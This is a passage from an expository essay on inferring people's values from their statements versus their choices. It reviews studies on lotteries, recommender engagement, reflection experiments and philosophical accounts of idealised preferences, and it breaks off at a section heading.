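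The number of possible choices grows much faster than the number of features a message has to cover, which helps to explain this result. Three colours and three shapes make nine kinds of object, and there are 84 ways to pick three of them to choose between. With six colours and six shapes there are 7,140 ways, but the number of separate colours and shapes only rises from 6 to 12. The messages also held up better when the teacher network had less training. Two examples is a tight limit, and neural networks that invent a code are a loose model of people, but Yu and colleagues cite a 2023 study of human teachers that also found language more useful for harder material.

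In the robot game, messages did as well as demonstrations when both players saw the same things, whereas in the lottery experiment people's instructions did worse than their choices. The teachers in the robot game could read the right values off a screen, while the people choosing lotteries had to work out their own. The experiments differ in too many other ways for this to prove much, but it fits the idea that people find it at least as hard to know or describe their own preferences as to get the description across.

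### General descriptions and particular judgments

*Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation* (Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues, 2025) compared several ways of describing a person to a language model, which then predicted that person's ratings, such as whether they would call a comment toxic or agree with a political opinion. The descriptions included a sample of the person's other ratings, a value profile (a short text about what the person seemed to care about), and demographic details such as age and religion.

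They measured how much each description helped by the reduction in the model's loss on the person's actual ratings:

information = average loss without the description − average loss with it

If example ratings cut the loss from 1.00 to 0.80 and a profile cuts it to 0.86, the profile keeps 70% (0.14/0.20) of the information in the examples. In the four largest datasets, the best profiles kept more than 70%. Demographic details added little, except in a survey of political opinions, where knowing someone's party or ideology helped a lot.

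A second language model, rather than the people themselves, wrote these profiles from the same sample of ratings, so each profile summarizes the ratings, much as Claude's instructions summarized choices between lotteries. In one of the four datasets, the researchers treated each of several thousand named values and duties as a separate rater, so the "raters" weren't people. The study therefore shows that a page of text can hold most of the useful information in a set of judgments, but it doesn't test how well people describe themselves.

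The ratings were also statements, since people gave them when asked, but they were particular judgments, and they did better than a general description. This may partly explain the lottery result too, because the choices there were particular and the instructions were general. If so, Alice could help her assistant more by telling it what she thinks of ten dishes than by explaining her approach to lunch.

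One advantage of a profile is that the person can read and correct it. The predictions also change sensibly with the text. In one example, the model gave a 92% chance that the rater would call refusing a vaccine moral when the profile stressed individual liberty, and a 94% chance that the rater would call it immoral when the profile put the collective good first. When Sorensen and colleagues showed another model two profiles and two predictions, it matched them correctly 80 to 96% of the time, depending on the dataset.

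However, they admit that several sets of values could fit the same ratings, and that the model which writes the profile may be guessing between them. Someone who rates few comments as toxic may value free speech or may just not be easily offended. She could say which if the researchers showed her the profile, but the study leaves it to future research to ask whether people feel well represented.

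### What a disagreement means

In these experiments, people's words and choices usually agree, and one contains more detail than the other. A direct conflict between them is a different problem. A smoker may tell her friends that she wants to quit but smoke twenty cigarettes a day. An employer may say that he treats all applicants equally but regularly turn down black applicants in favour of white ones with the same qualifications. Most people would believe that the smoker wants to quit, but would judge the employer by his record rather than his words.

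No general rule about whether to trust words or deeds gives both of these answers. People seem to reach them by drawing on other evidence. The employer has legal and commercial reasons to say he believes in equality whatever he thinks, so his saying so is weak evidence that he does. The smoker gains less by saying that she wants to quit, and people know that nicotine can make smokers act against their wishes. She may also have bought patches or thrown away half a packet, which would support what she says. The employer did not remove names from the applications before reading them, though he could have.

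If we change these details, the answers change. A smoker who mentions quitting only at her doctor's surgery, and has never tried, may just be polite. An employer who is horrified when he sees his own figures, and removes names from applications the next day, may well have valued equality all along. *The Inversion Problem* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2023) describes a case like the employer's. An audit of Facebook found that its feed ranked posts lower if they came from friends of another race or, in India, another religion. Users said they valued these posts just as much as others, but the feed had learned from their past clicks, many of which were probably hasty.

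A person's statements and choices may both reflect her values accurately. A smoker may love smoking and want to live to ninety, and may never have decided how much of one she would give up for the other. In that case, it is a mistake to expect her statements and choices to reveal a single ranking.

Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues call this an inversion problem: the goal is to learn about a state of mind, but the data record only behaviour. Their example is a "smart" pantry that orders more of whatever its owner eats. The owner can't resist Doritos and so used to buy only small bags, but the pantry orders larger and larger ones. As with Alice's cakes, more data would improve the pantry's predictions without showing how many Doritos the owner wants to eat.

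The same problem can arise without any temptation. Studies suggest that radiologists may make up to 25% more errors at the end of a shift than at the start. A program that learns to predict what radiologists write about an X-ray will copy the errors they make when tired along with their good diagnoses, although no radiologist would want it to.

### How two kinds of content can look the same

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, work out mathematically how an inner conflict affects what a website can learn from its users. Their model divides the user into a deliberate self and an impulsive one. The deliberate self gets an average value v from each post until she has had enough, and q is the probability after each post that she still wants more. The time it takes to read a post would be worth W to her elsewhere. The impulsive self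 doesn't weigh anything up. Each post has a probability p of hooking it, in which case the user carries on to the next post whether she wants to or not. Kleinberg and colleagues call p the "moreishness" of the content. If the user visits at all, the averages for each visit are:

posts viewed = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

benefit to the user = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

In each line, the first term comes from the posts she wants to see, and the second from those she sees after she has had enough. Suppose that v = 2 and W = 1 on two different websites:

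| | q | p | Posts wanted | Posts viewed | Benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfying website | 9/10 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Moreish website | 5/6 | 4/5 | 6 | 10 | 2 |

The average visit lasts for 10 posts on both websites, but the user benefits five times as much from a visit to the first. If the second website makes its posts even more moreish, raising p to 6/7, the average visit grows to 12 posts and the benefit falls to zero. Any further increase makes the benefit negative. The user would foresee this and stop visiting, so measured engagement would be highest just before she left.

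The company can tell the two websites apart using evidence from outside the visit. It could ask users how many posts they had wanted to see, and the answers would average ten on one site and six on the other. It could also check whether people are more or less satisfied after longer visits. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that surveys produce far less data than clicks, but a small survey may be enough to show what kind of content a website has. If the content is the satisfying kind, the company can then learn a great deal from the clicks.

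This is a sensible division of labour, but the model defines the deliberate self's preferences as the real ones, so it does not prove that people's statements are right. Someone who thought the fun of the four extra posts should count would calculate a different benefit from the same visit, and nothing in the data would show that they were wrong.

### What people do on platforms and what they say they want

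Twitter, now X, ranks posts by predicting whether a user will reply, repost, linger and so on. In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) checked the results against what users said they wanted. In February 2023 they collected, for each of 806 users, the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown and the ten latest tweets from accounts the user followed. The users then said whether they wanted to see more tweets like each one.

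Overall, users liked the algorithm's tweets slightly better than those in the plain chronological list, by 0.06 standard deviations, but for political tweets they preferred the chronological list by 0.18 standard deviations. The algorithm's political tweets were much angrier, by 0.75 standard deviations, and its tweets in general made users feel worse about their political opponents. Twitter's own experiments had already shown that the algorithm led people to spend more time on the site. So on politics, people gave more time to a selection they said they liked less. However, this stated preference was fairly small, and across all tweets, what people said they liked hardly conflicted with how they spent their time.

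Milli and colleagues also ranked the same tweets by what users said they wanted. The resulting lists were less angry and less partisan, but almost all of this reduction came from removing tweets by the other side and attacks on the user's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as before. The Facebook audit found the reverse, with people's words less biased towards their own group than their clicks were. Perhaps people are ashamed of favouring their own race but not of favouring their own party. The researchers had only about 20 tweets per user to choose from, and civil tweets from the other side may have been scarce, but the result is still a reason not to assume that people's statements reflect better values than their choices do.

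A newer study suggests that the kind of behaviour matters as much as the difference between words and deeds. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, compared the values that American users of X said they held with the values that a language model found in posts. Posts from the accounts people followed matched their stated values moderately well, with an average correlation of 0.30, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relationship. The other correlations varied a good deal:

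| Posts that | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| the user reposted | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| the user liked | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| the user replied to | −0.07 | 0.06 |
| the algorithm promoted | −0.23 | −0.04 |

People often reply to a post because they object to it, so a learner that treats replies as approval has the wrong observation model. This mistake could have large effects because X's ranking formula has given a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. If Democrats argue with posts they dislike and the algorithm then shows them more such posts, that would explain the bottom row of the table. Epstein and colleagues say this explanation still needs a causal test, and their data on individual engagement cover only 961 actions by 149 people.

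Reposts and likes agree with what people say they value, but this may be because they are nearly statements themselves, since they also tell other people what one approves of. The agreement therefore doesn't show that they are more trustworthy than other behaviour. Whom people follow is perhaps better evidence, although they may choose that partly for show too.

In *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*, Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues (2023) recommended articles to people based on what they said they ideally wanted to read. First, 898 people rated 52 news articles for how much they would "actually" like to read each one and how much they would "ideally" like to. The researchers used these ratings to train an "actual" model and an "ideal" model that could recommend articles to new people. The "ideal" model was more likely to suggest tips on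 personal finance, while the "actual" model was more likely to suggest a paternity scandal.

In the main experiment, the two models picked different articles for 2,504 people. These people chose to read the recommended article 52% of the time when it came from the "actual" model and 40% of the time when it came from the "ideal" one. Everyone then read the article, whatever they had chosen. On a scale from 1 to 7, the "actual" articles scored higher for enjoyment (4.02 compared with 3.52), and the "ideal" ones scored higher for leaving the reader better off (3.91 compared with 3.20) and for time well spent (4.26 compared with 3.87). People also said that they would pay about a fifth more for the "ideal" service and were slightly more likely to want to use it again.

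The paper's title says that ideal preferences make users better off, but the experiment measured whether users said they were better off. Users stated both sets of preferences, and every result except their choice of article was also self-reported. Someone who says she would ideally read about pensions will probably also say reading about pensions did her good. The wish to use the service again is more informative because it isn't obviously tied to either kind of preference, but the difference there was only 0.18 points on the seven-point scale.

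### Finding a yardstick

The source that does best in a comparison tends to be the one that most resembles the test:

| Study | What the test measured | What did best |
|---|---|---|
| Ellis and Huang | Later choices between similar lotteries | Earlier choices |
| Sorensen and colleagues | More ratings by the same person | Earlier ratings |
| Khambatta and colleagues | Choice of article and enjoyment | What people "actually" wanted |
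| Khambatta and colleagues | Feeling better off and time well spent | What people "ideally" wanted |

The robot game is an exception because the researchers had fixed the value of every object, and the scoring used neither the messages nor the demonstrations. This approach works only when somebody else decides what is valuable. A player who earns points for pink circles cannot be wrong about wanting them, ashamed to admit wanting them, or tempted by yellow ones, and those are the situations in which people's words and actions differ.

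With real values, every test is itself a record of something the person says or does. But a researcher can look for tests that differ from both sources being compared, and use several with different weaknesses. Suppose Alice tries two assistants that order her lunch, one based on her receipts and the other on her request for toast. The researcher should look only at days when the assistants would order different lunches, since the other days can't show which is better. The researcher could then record whether she sends the lunch back, whether she is glad of it when asked privately a week later, and which assistant she keeps once she has tried both and has to pay. Sending lunch back is open to the same temptation as ordering it, her answer a week later may flatter her a little, and she may keep an assistant out of habit. But if the same assistant did better on all three tests, it would be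 hard to attribute the result to any one of these faults.

The tests should also be fair to both statements and choices. Ellis and Huang compared 13 choices with an average of 239 characters of text, and follow-up questions might have drawn out more information. The tests should include unfamiliar situations, such as a new café or a week of illness, because a record of old habits will always do well when nothing has changed.

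Alice might still send the toast back at noon and, a week later, wish that she had eaten it. Formal methods can weigh contradictory sources, but only after someone has specified which kinds of error to expect from each. Researchers should do this before seeing the results, because afterwards they could choose assumptions that make either assistant win. Many people would let Alice decide once she has seen both records and thought them over. This treats her considered judgment as the standard, which is reasonable only if thinking it over brings her closer to what she values.

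## Whether considered judgments are better evidence

Alice's friends would probably tell her to think about what she really wants. Many philosophers and AI researchers would give the same advice, and their argument for it has three steps:

1. Some of a person's choices and opinions are mistakes by that person's own standards, so the person would disown them after learning more or thinking for longer.
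2. Reflection tends to remove such mistakes.
3. What survives reflection is therefore closer to the person's values, and better evidence of them.

The first step is hard to deny. *Algorithms as A Vehicle to Reflective Equilibrium* (Ludwig, Mullainathan and colleagues, 2025) cites a survey in which more than half of Americans in their sixties and seventies wished they had saved more when they were younger. Some of this may be hindsight, but probably not all. The second step is a psychological claim that experiments can test. The third step doesn't quite follow from the other two, because reflection might correct someone's mistakes and also lead them to give up something they care about.

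### From justice to AI

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), the philosopher John Rawls described a method of reflection that ends in a state he called reflective equilibrium. Someone who follows it starts only with the moral judgments she feels sure of when she is calm and has nothing to gain. She then looks for general principles that explain them. Where a principle and a judgment conflict, she gives up whichever seems less certain, and keeps adjusting both until they fit. Suppose Alice believes people should always keep their promises, but is sure she was right to miss a lunch she had promised a friend to take a neighbour to hospital. She would probably weaken the principle to allow for emergencies. If she had missed the lunch because of light rain, she might keep the principle and admit she was wrong.

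Ludwig and colleagues extend the idea from justice to everyday decisions, such as how much to save. They write D(X) for what a person chooses in circumstances X, and D\*(X) for what she would choose if she had all the information available at the time and thought it through carefully. Her error is

ε(X) = D(X) − D\*(X)

People who rely on revealed preference assume that this error is close to zero. An employer who enrols every worker in a pension by default assumes that they all err by saving too little. Designers of typical recommender systems assume that the errors of similar people cancel out. Ludwig and colleagues want to avoid all three assumptions, but then they need a way to find out D\*(X), which nobody can observe. They suggest checking whether a person sticks to her decision when someone describes the options differently or tries to persuade her to change it. They admit that this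 test is imperfect, and a stubborn person would pass it without reflecting.

In 2004 Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed a more ambitious target for a powerful AI system, called coherent extrapolated volition. The system would work out what humanity would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and act where those wishes agreed. For example, someone who wants a diamond might ask for box A, not knowing that the diamond is in box B. Giving them box A would respect their decision but not their wish for the diamond. Most cases are harder, so Yudkowsky wanted the system to allow for uncertainty about what people would conclude, contradictions among their wishes, and how strange the conclusions might seem to people today.

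Rawls describes reflection that a person carries out, whereas Yudkowsky wants a machine to predict the result of reflection that nobody has carried out. That prediction also needs evidence, and the most direct evidence available is how people's judgments change when they reflect.

Irving and Askell turned this question into a research programme in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019). They wanted to train AI systems by asking people about their values, but people's answers are shaped by limited knowledge, biases, and beliefs they might give up on reflection. One remedy they discussed was debate, in which two AI systems argue for different answers and a person judges between them. This works only if the judges tend to favour the better answer, which depends on people at least as much as on AI. Irving and Askell therefore proposed experiments with human debaters. Questions of fact are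 the easiest to start with, because the judges' decisions can be checked against known answers, which questions about values lack.

### Correcting one's own choices

Economists have been testing whether people correct their mistakes since the 1950s, mostly with lotteries. In 1952 the economist Maurice Allais showed the statistician Leonard Savage a problem much like the one below, in which each lottery has 100 tickets:

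| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First choice: A | $500,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| First choice: B | $0 | $2,500,000 | $500,000 |
| Second choice: C | $500,000 | $500,000 | $0 |
| Second choice: D | $0 | $2,500,000 | $0 |

Many people prefer A to B but D to C, as Savage did at first. Savage's own theory included a rule, the independence axiom, that tickets paying the same under two options give no reason to prefer either. Tickets 12 to 100 pay the same under A as under B, and the same under C as under D, so only the other eleven should matter. On those, A is identical to C and B is identical to D, so someone who prefers A to B should also prefer C to D. Savage decided that choosing D had been an error and switched to C. Allais thought the original choices were reasonable, because A is the only option that guarantees a prize.

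Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, gave 110 people, mostly students, the chance to do what Savage did. For each of six rules, participants first decided whether to let the rule choose a lottery for them or to choose for themselves. On average, about 85% accepted each rule. Participants then faced choices in which people often break the rules. Finally, anyone who had broken a rule they had accepted saw the rule and their choices side by side, and could change their choices, drop the rule or leave the conflict alone. Any of these decisions could determine their pay.

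Accepting a rule didn't make people follow it. Those who had accepted a rule broke it 30% of the time, and those who had declined it broke it 24% of the time. The table shows what people did when they saw the conflict. Some rows don't add up to 100% because a few people made other changes:

| Rule | Changed choices to fit | Dropped the rule | Left the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the same way if asked twice | 79% | 0% | 13% |
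| Ignore options you wouldn't pick anyway | 78% | 2% | 19% |
| Don't prefer in circles (transitivity) | 66% | 5% | 17% |
| Ignore a change to an outcome that both lotteries share | 55% | 0% | 41% |
| Independence | 34% | 16% | 47% |
| Take the lottery with better chances throughout | 29% | 21% | 49% |
| All six rules | 47% | 13% | 37% |
| Deliberately absurd rules | 20% | 35% | 33% |

The absurd rules were the opposites of the six sensible ones. Under one, for example, anyone who preferred lottery A to lottery B, and B to C, had to prefer C to A. Participants accepted these rules only about 10% of the time. But when they accepted one and then broke it, they changed their choices to fit it in 20% of cases, so some people will go along with almost any rule they have accepted. The 47% for the sensible rules is well above this 20%, although the difference is doubtful for independence. In an online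 version with 500 people, participants changed their choices to fit independence in 31% of cases, and to fit its absurd opposite just as often.

The online study also included a test of puzzles with tempting wrong answers. People with below-average scores were about twice as likely to change their choices to fit independence as to drop the rule, while those with above-average scores did each about equally often. One would expect the reverse if careful thought led people to Savage's conclusion. Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, reanalysed the original data and repeated part of the experiment with 451 people. They found good evidence that people see their violations as mistakes for only two of the six rules, transitivity and ignoring irrelevant options. They suggest that people may not recognise violations of more complicated rules even when somebody points them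 out.

In *Reconsidering Risk Aversion* (2020), Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball asked 596 students to make hypothetical decisions about investing for retirement, and gave them the same decision several times in different forms. They then showed the students pairs of their answers that conflicted and asked whether it made sense to choose differently, without asking them to accept any rules. Among the 237 students who returned for a second session two to four weeks later, inconsistent answers fell from 22.4% of possible cases to 8.4%, and circular preferences fell from 38.1% to 5.3%. Students revised their answers 46% of the time when those answers conflicted, but only 1.9% of the time when asked to reconsider answers that already agreed.

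Revised choices were also more consistent across sessions than first choices, which suggests that people were approaching a stable view. Benjamin and colleagues estimate that the variance of random errors fell by about 70%, with no clear change in the average willingness to take risks. This reduces the size of a typical error by about 45%, which is roughly equivalent to raising β by a factor of 1.8 without changing the reward function.

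The wording of the questions may have exaggerated the improvement. The researchers told students that they had chosen one option in one question "but" another elsewhere, and the researchers now think that "but" hinted at a mistake. The 1.9% figure can't rule this out, because those students saw no conflict and so had no hint to follow. Still, the students didn't agree with everything. Throughout both sessions, they kept breaking the rule that a choice shouldn't depend on what might have happened earlier but didn't. Nobody checked whether the students went on to invest real money in line with their revised answers.

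### Standing by a choice

Slovic and Tversky (1974) found people much less willing to revise their choices. Their 29 participants made hypothetical choices like Savage's, read an argument against their choice, and chose again. Breaking the independence rule remained the most common pattern. In a second experiment, participants rated the argument for breaking the rule as more convincing than the argument for keeping it, although most kept it when choosing in Allais's problem.

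A later experiment with 147 people and real payments produced the same overall result, with about 41% breaking the rule both before and after reading an argument, but many people switched in each direction. Each person read only the argument against their own choice. Of the 60 people who had broken the rule, 32 began to follow it after reading Savage's case, and of the 87 who had followed it, 31 switched to the pattern that Allais defended after reading the case for it. Reflection therefore led people to different choices depending on what they read.

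Benjamin and colleagues suggest that Nielsen and Rehbeck found more support for the rules because a short rule looks compelling when nobody mentions the reasons for breaking it. One such reason is the regret someone would feel after giving up a guaranteed prize and winning nothing.

Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026), in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, designed an experiment to make those reasons visible. They left out the absurd rules, whose presence may have made the sensible ones look better, and displayed the lotteries so that people could see what they might regret. In one problem, both lotteries gave a 20% chance of the top prize of €30, but the first gave a 62% chance of winning something and the second 58%, so the first is better by the usual standard. But there was a 20% chance that the first would pay nothing when the second would pay €30, and someone who expects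 to regret that might sensibly choose the second.

Herweg and colleagues tested 237 people on four rules. They counted a violation as a mistake if the person ended up accepting the rule and following it, and as intentional if the person ended up rejecting the rule and still breaking it. About 70% of the violations that fitted one of these descriptions were intentional, though this figure probably includes some people who never understood the rule and changed nothing. The researchers chose lotteries that gave people a reason to break the rules, and Nielsen and Rehbeck chose lotteries that tend to produce violations, so neither experiment shows how often ordinary choices are mistakes.

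The experiments are reasonably consistent with each other if people correct a conflict when they can see it and can't think of a good reason for it. Circular preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A, are hard to defend once someone has noticed them, but wanting a guaranteed prize is not. If people are asked to reflect on a rule without being shown the reason for breaking it, some of their deliberate choices will look like mistakes.

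### Choosing in a hurry

A person can also make a mistake by choosing too quickly. Agan, Davenport and colleagues (2023), in *Automating Automaticity*, asked 981 people to choose four films from a list. Each film came with a recommendation from a stranger, whose randomly assigned name suggested a race and gender. In the rushed half of the experiment, participants had five minutes and a clock that counted down in milliseconds, while in the other half they had fifteen minutes and were told this was plenty.

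Rushed participants were 3.1 percentage points more likely to choose a film if the recommender's name suggested someone from their own group. For unrushed participants, the difference was 1.4 points. The researchers then trained one recommendation algorithm on each set of choices. The algorithm trained on rushed choices ranked films recommended by the user's own group 2.7 places higher than other films, while the one trained on unrushed choices ranked them about one place higher.

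A second experiment, with 753 white men, is harder to interpret. The bias in their choices was 0.5 points when they were rushed and 0.8 points when they weren't, and neither figure was statistically different from zero. But the algorithms favoured the men's own group by 3.3 places when trained on rushed choices and 1.9 when trained on unrushed ones. Agan and colleagues explain that an algorithm averages over many similar cases, which can expose and enlarge a bias too small to detect in the choices themselves. That may explain why both algorithms were biased, but it doesn't show that haste caused the difference between them, since haste hadn't made the men's choices more biased.

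The same research included an audit of Facebook, which found racial and religious bias in the feed but no detectable bias in suggestions of new friends. Users reported thinking more carefully about whom to befriend than about which posts to click on. The audit's results are what one would expect if careless clicks contributed to the feed's bias, though the researchers acknowledge that the two systems differ in other ways.

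For convenience, Agan and colleagues call people's slower choices their preferences, but they accept that nobody can be certain what a person's true preferences are. A prejudiced person who used the extra time to hide their prejudice would also choose more fairly. Most people would want a recommender to use the slower choices whether those choices show true preferences or hide prejudice, but that is partly because they disapprove of prejudice.

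### When thinking makes judgments worse

In 1991 Wilson and Schooler asked students to taste five strawberry jams that experts had ranked. Students who only rated the jams agreed with the experts fairly well, with an average correlation of 0.55. For students who first wrote down why they liked or disliked each jam, the correlation was only 0.11. In a second study, students who analysed their reasons before choosing university courses also made choices that agreed less with expert opinion. Wilson and Schooler argue that people write down the reasons that are easiest to put into words, and then change their minds to match. A student may find it easier to write about lumps than about flavour, even if she enjoys the jam for its flavour.

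Expert opinion is a questionable standard here, because a student who loves a jam that experts dislike isn't making a mistake. A later study by Wilson and colleagues avoided this problem by measuring how happy people were with a poster they had chosen to take home. A few weeks later, those who had analysed their reasons before choosing were less happy with their posters than those who hadn't.

These results are a problem for anyone who defines a value as something a person would cite as a reason, because the reasons people cite when asked may not be the ones that matter to them. But writing down reasons doesn't always do harm. Benjamin and colleagues describe two papers in which it reduced or eliminated the effect of how a problem was worded, and note that explaining one's reasoning often helps with mathematics. It would probably help Alice choose a pension, too. It seems to do most harm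 when a choice depends on feelings or on other things that are hard to put into words, such as whether she likes the cake.

Explicit reasoning seems better suited to moral judgments, and professional philosophers ought to be good at it. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015) gave philosophers and other academics moral puzzles, including versions of the trolley problem, in which saving several people means that one other person dies. The philosophers' answers depended on the order of the puzzles and on whether the text described the outcomes as lives saved or lives lost. They were no less susceptible to these effects than the other academics. Asking them to pause and consider different ways of describing the case didn't reduce the effects, nor did familiarity with the puzzles or having a stable opinion beforehand.

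The pause was short, so it was a weak test of reflection. But many of these philosophers had spent years thinking about such problems, and that is harder to dismiss. The students in the study by Benjamin and colleagues saw two of their own answers in conflict, whereas the philosophers had to imagine how they might have answered a different version, and nobody showed them that the order or wording had influenced them. People may reflect at length without finding a mistake that they would correct at once if they saw it.

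### Huckleberry Finn's conscience

In Mark Twain's novel, Huckleberry Finn helps Jim escape from slavery and begins to feel guilty. Huck has learned to see Jim as the property of Miss Watson, who has never harmed Huck. He thinks it over, decides he ought to turn Jim in, and sets off in a canoe to do it. But when he meets two men hunting for runaway slaves, he lies to protect Jim, and afterwards he blames himself for being weak.

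The philosopher Jonathan Bennett used this story in 1974 as an example of sympathy conflicting with a bad morality. Huck's principles are wrong and his feelings are right, but he has no argument against his principles. Nomy Arpaly gives Huck more credit in *Unprincipled Virtue* (2003). In Arpaly's view, Huck's time with Jim leads him to see Jim as a person like himself, and he acts on this even though he never puts it into words. He therefore acts for a good moral reason while believing he is doing wrong.

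Huckleberry Finn helps Jim escape slavery, although he believes this is wrong. When he reflects, he keeps that mistaken belief and rejects the better value, his concern for Jim. A learner that trusted his considered judgment would therefore return Jim to slavery, while one that learned from his behaviour would help Jim escape. Huck's concern doesn't fit the usual definition of a value very well, because he can cite only reasons against helping Jim.

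One reply is that Huck didn't reflect properly. Under Rawls's method, his strong reluctance to betray Jim should have counted as evidence against the principle that people can be property, but Huck never considers giving up that principle. Later in the novel he writes to Miss Watson telling her where Jim is, then remembers Jim's kindness and tears up the letter. This further reflection changes his decision, but he still believes he is doing wrong and expects to go to hell for it.

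The reply is good, but it means that proper reflection has to take a person's actions and feelings into account, so a considered judgment can't simply replace them as evidence. The reply also relies on readers already knowing that slavery is wrong. A slave owner would describe Huck's lie as a moment of weakness, much as Alice's friends describe her eating the cake. In both stories, someone decides on one thing and does another, and most people side with Alice's decision but with Huck's action. The difference comes from their own moral views, which a learner would need as a normative assumption.

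### Different routes to different conclusions

Even perfect reflection may not lead to a single answer. Sobel raised a version of this problem in a 1994 article on theories that define a good life as the one a fully informed person would choose. To compare every life she could lead, Alice would need to know what each is like from the inside. But some experiences exclude others. She can't know what it is like to spend her whole life in a remote village, knowing nothing of cities, while also remembering her years in a city. If she lived the lives one after another, the earlier ones would affect how she experienced the later ones, and if she forgot each life before starting the next, she couldn't compare them.

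Rosati argued in 1995 that becoming fully informed might turn someone into a very different person. A fully informed Alice might be bored by her old friends and no longer enjoy food. It isn't clear why the actual Alice should defer to her any more than to a well-informed stranger.

More recently, Carlsmith has argued in *On the Limits of Idealized Values* that a person can be idealised in many ways, that these may lead to different conclusions, and that the person's present attitudes may not favour any one of them. Someone has to choose how much Alice learns, in what order, whom she talks to and when she stops. If these choices affect the answer, whoever makes them has partly decided what Alice's values are. The experiment with 147 people gives a small example, since the researchers could move people towards Savage or Allais by choosing which argument to show them.

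One of several replies is Peter Railton's 1986 proposal that Alice ask what her informed self would want for her as she actually is. An informed Alice who no longer enjoys cake could still recognise that the actual Alice does. This deals with some of Rosati's worry, but if different ways of becoming informed produce different Alices, the actual Alice still wouldn't know which of them to ask.

Another reply is to let Alice choose the conditions herself. Yudkowsky's proposal includes this idea, since the extrapolation is meant to follow the method people would want. However, she could choose a method hastily. Reflecting on the choice first would require another method, and two people could end up with different methods that each support their own use. For example, a devout person might trust prayer and study of scripture, while a sceptic might trust experiments and argument.

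A more cautious approach is to rely only on conclusions that people reach by many different routes. If Alice decides to eat less cake after talking to a doctor, after talking to a pastry chef and after keeping a food diary for a week, her decision probably isn't due to the order of events. This is close to what Yudkowsky meant by acting only where wishes cohere. The approach may leave a learner with no answer to many of the hardest questions. Somebody also has to decide which routes count, because if a year in a cult counted, nearly no conclusion would be reached by every route.

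For a learner, however, the end point of reflection matters less than whether an hour of thought improves a judgment. Benjamin and colleagues assume that judgments improve as conditions get closer to the ideal, but acknowledge that this could be false, because removing one flaw can make matters worse if others remain. Wilson and Schooler's jam tasters may be an example, as they thought more about the question but could describe their tastes only poorly. Sobel, Rosati and Carlsmith therefore have a strong case against defining someone's values as whatever ideal reflection would produce, but a much weaker case against using considered judgments as evidence. Imperfect evidence can still be useful if a learner knows roughly what errors it contains.

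### Which kinds of reflection help

Showing people that two of their own answers conflict has the best experimental support. It works for simple rules such as transitivity, and it seems to reduce random error without pushing people towards a particular answer. It is much less reliable for rules that people have reasons to reject, so people should also be free to say that the conflict makes sense.

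Information helps when someone is wrong about the facts, as in Yudkowsky's example of the diamond. The information may also have to be easy to understand. Ludwig and colleagues describe a study of court summonses in New York, where 47% of recipients failed to appear. A clearer form that put the time and place near the top reduced failures to appear by about 15%, which suggests that some people had missed court out of confusion rather than choice. We have less reason to expect the same benefit from facts that someone else has selected to support one side.

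Giving people more time has had mixed results. Removing time pressure reduced bias in one of the two film experiments, but a short pause didn't help the philosophers. People also get tired. In a version of Nielsen and Rehbeck's experiment where declining a rule cost $1, participants left 33% of conflicts unresolved at their first opportunity to revise and 65% at their last. The quality of people's attention probably matters more than how much time they have.

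An argument can change someone's opinion, but the change isn't evidence of improvement if an opposing argument would have moved other people the other way. A fairer test is to give everyone the best case for each side and see what they conclude. Group discussions and AI mediators can both do this, though they can add social pressure or the mediator's bias.

Alice's assistant could apply these findings on a quiet evening when she isn't hungry. It could show her the receipts next to her request for toast, correct any mistaken beliefs about what is in the food, and give her a fair case for each lunch. It should record her original answer, what changed her mind and what she goes on to eat. If she decides on toast every day but still shares a cake with her sister on Fridays, she may be giving in to temptation, but she may also care about those Fridays more than she has managed to say.

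## How deliberation is collected as data

When Alice finishes her evening of reflection, her assistant has to decide what to store. It could keep any of four kinds of record:

| Record | Example | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict | "Toast on weekdays" | Why she prefers toast, and whether she thought about it |
| Reasons | "I want some energy left in the afternoon" | How much this reason counts against others |
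| Change of mind | Cake before, toast afterwards | Whether an argument or social pressure changed it |
| Group text | "The office should order both" | What any of the people who agreed to it value |

### Interviews about values

If someone asks people what they value, they usually answer with goals, rules or slogans. Klingefjord and colleagues therefore designed their chatbot interviews to find out what people pay attention to when they choose. Each participant picked one of three questions that a user might put to ChatGPT. One came from a Christian girl considering an abortion, one from a parent whose son refuses to do his homework, and one from someone asking which weapons the rioters of January 6 used. The interview then went roughly as follows:

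1. The chatbot, which ran on GPT-4, asked what ChatGPT should consider in its reply, and what the participant would pay attention to in a similar choice.
2. If the participant gave a rule or a slogan, the chatbot asked what good thing the rule was there to protect.
3. If the participant got stuck, it asked about a time when they had lived by the value, or about someone they admired for doing so.
4. It checked that each criterion mattered to the participant in itself, and not merely as a means to something else.
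5. It wrote up the remaining criteria as a values card, which the participant could edit until satisfied.

Some participants began with slogans such as "Abortion is murder", but 97% of all participants ended up with a card. A card records reasons in more detail than most statements do. "Honesty" could become several cards, because one person pays attention to doubts about the evidence for what they say, another to how the listener might misunderstand it, and a third to whether the words feel true to who they are. If Alice says she values health, an interviewer might learn that she pays attention to whether she will feel awake at four o'clock. An assistant can apply that to a dish she has never tried.

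About 89% of participants felt well represented, which is encouraging, but people may also approve of a card because it makes them look good. And the earlier experiments on jam and posters suggest that the criteria people can put into words may not be the ones that guide their choices.

### The moral graph

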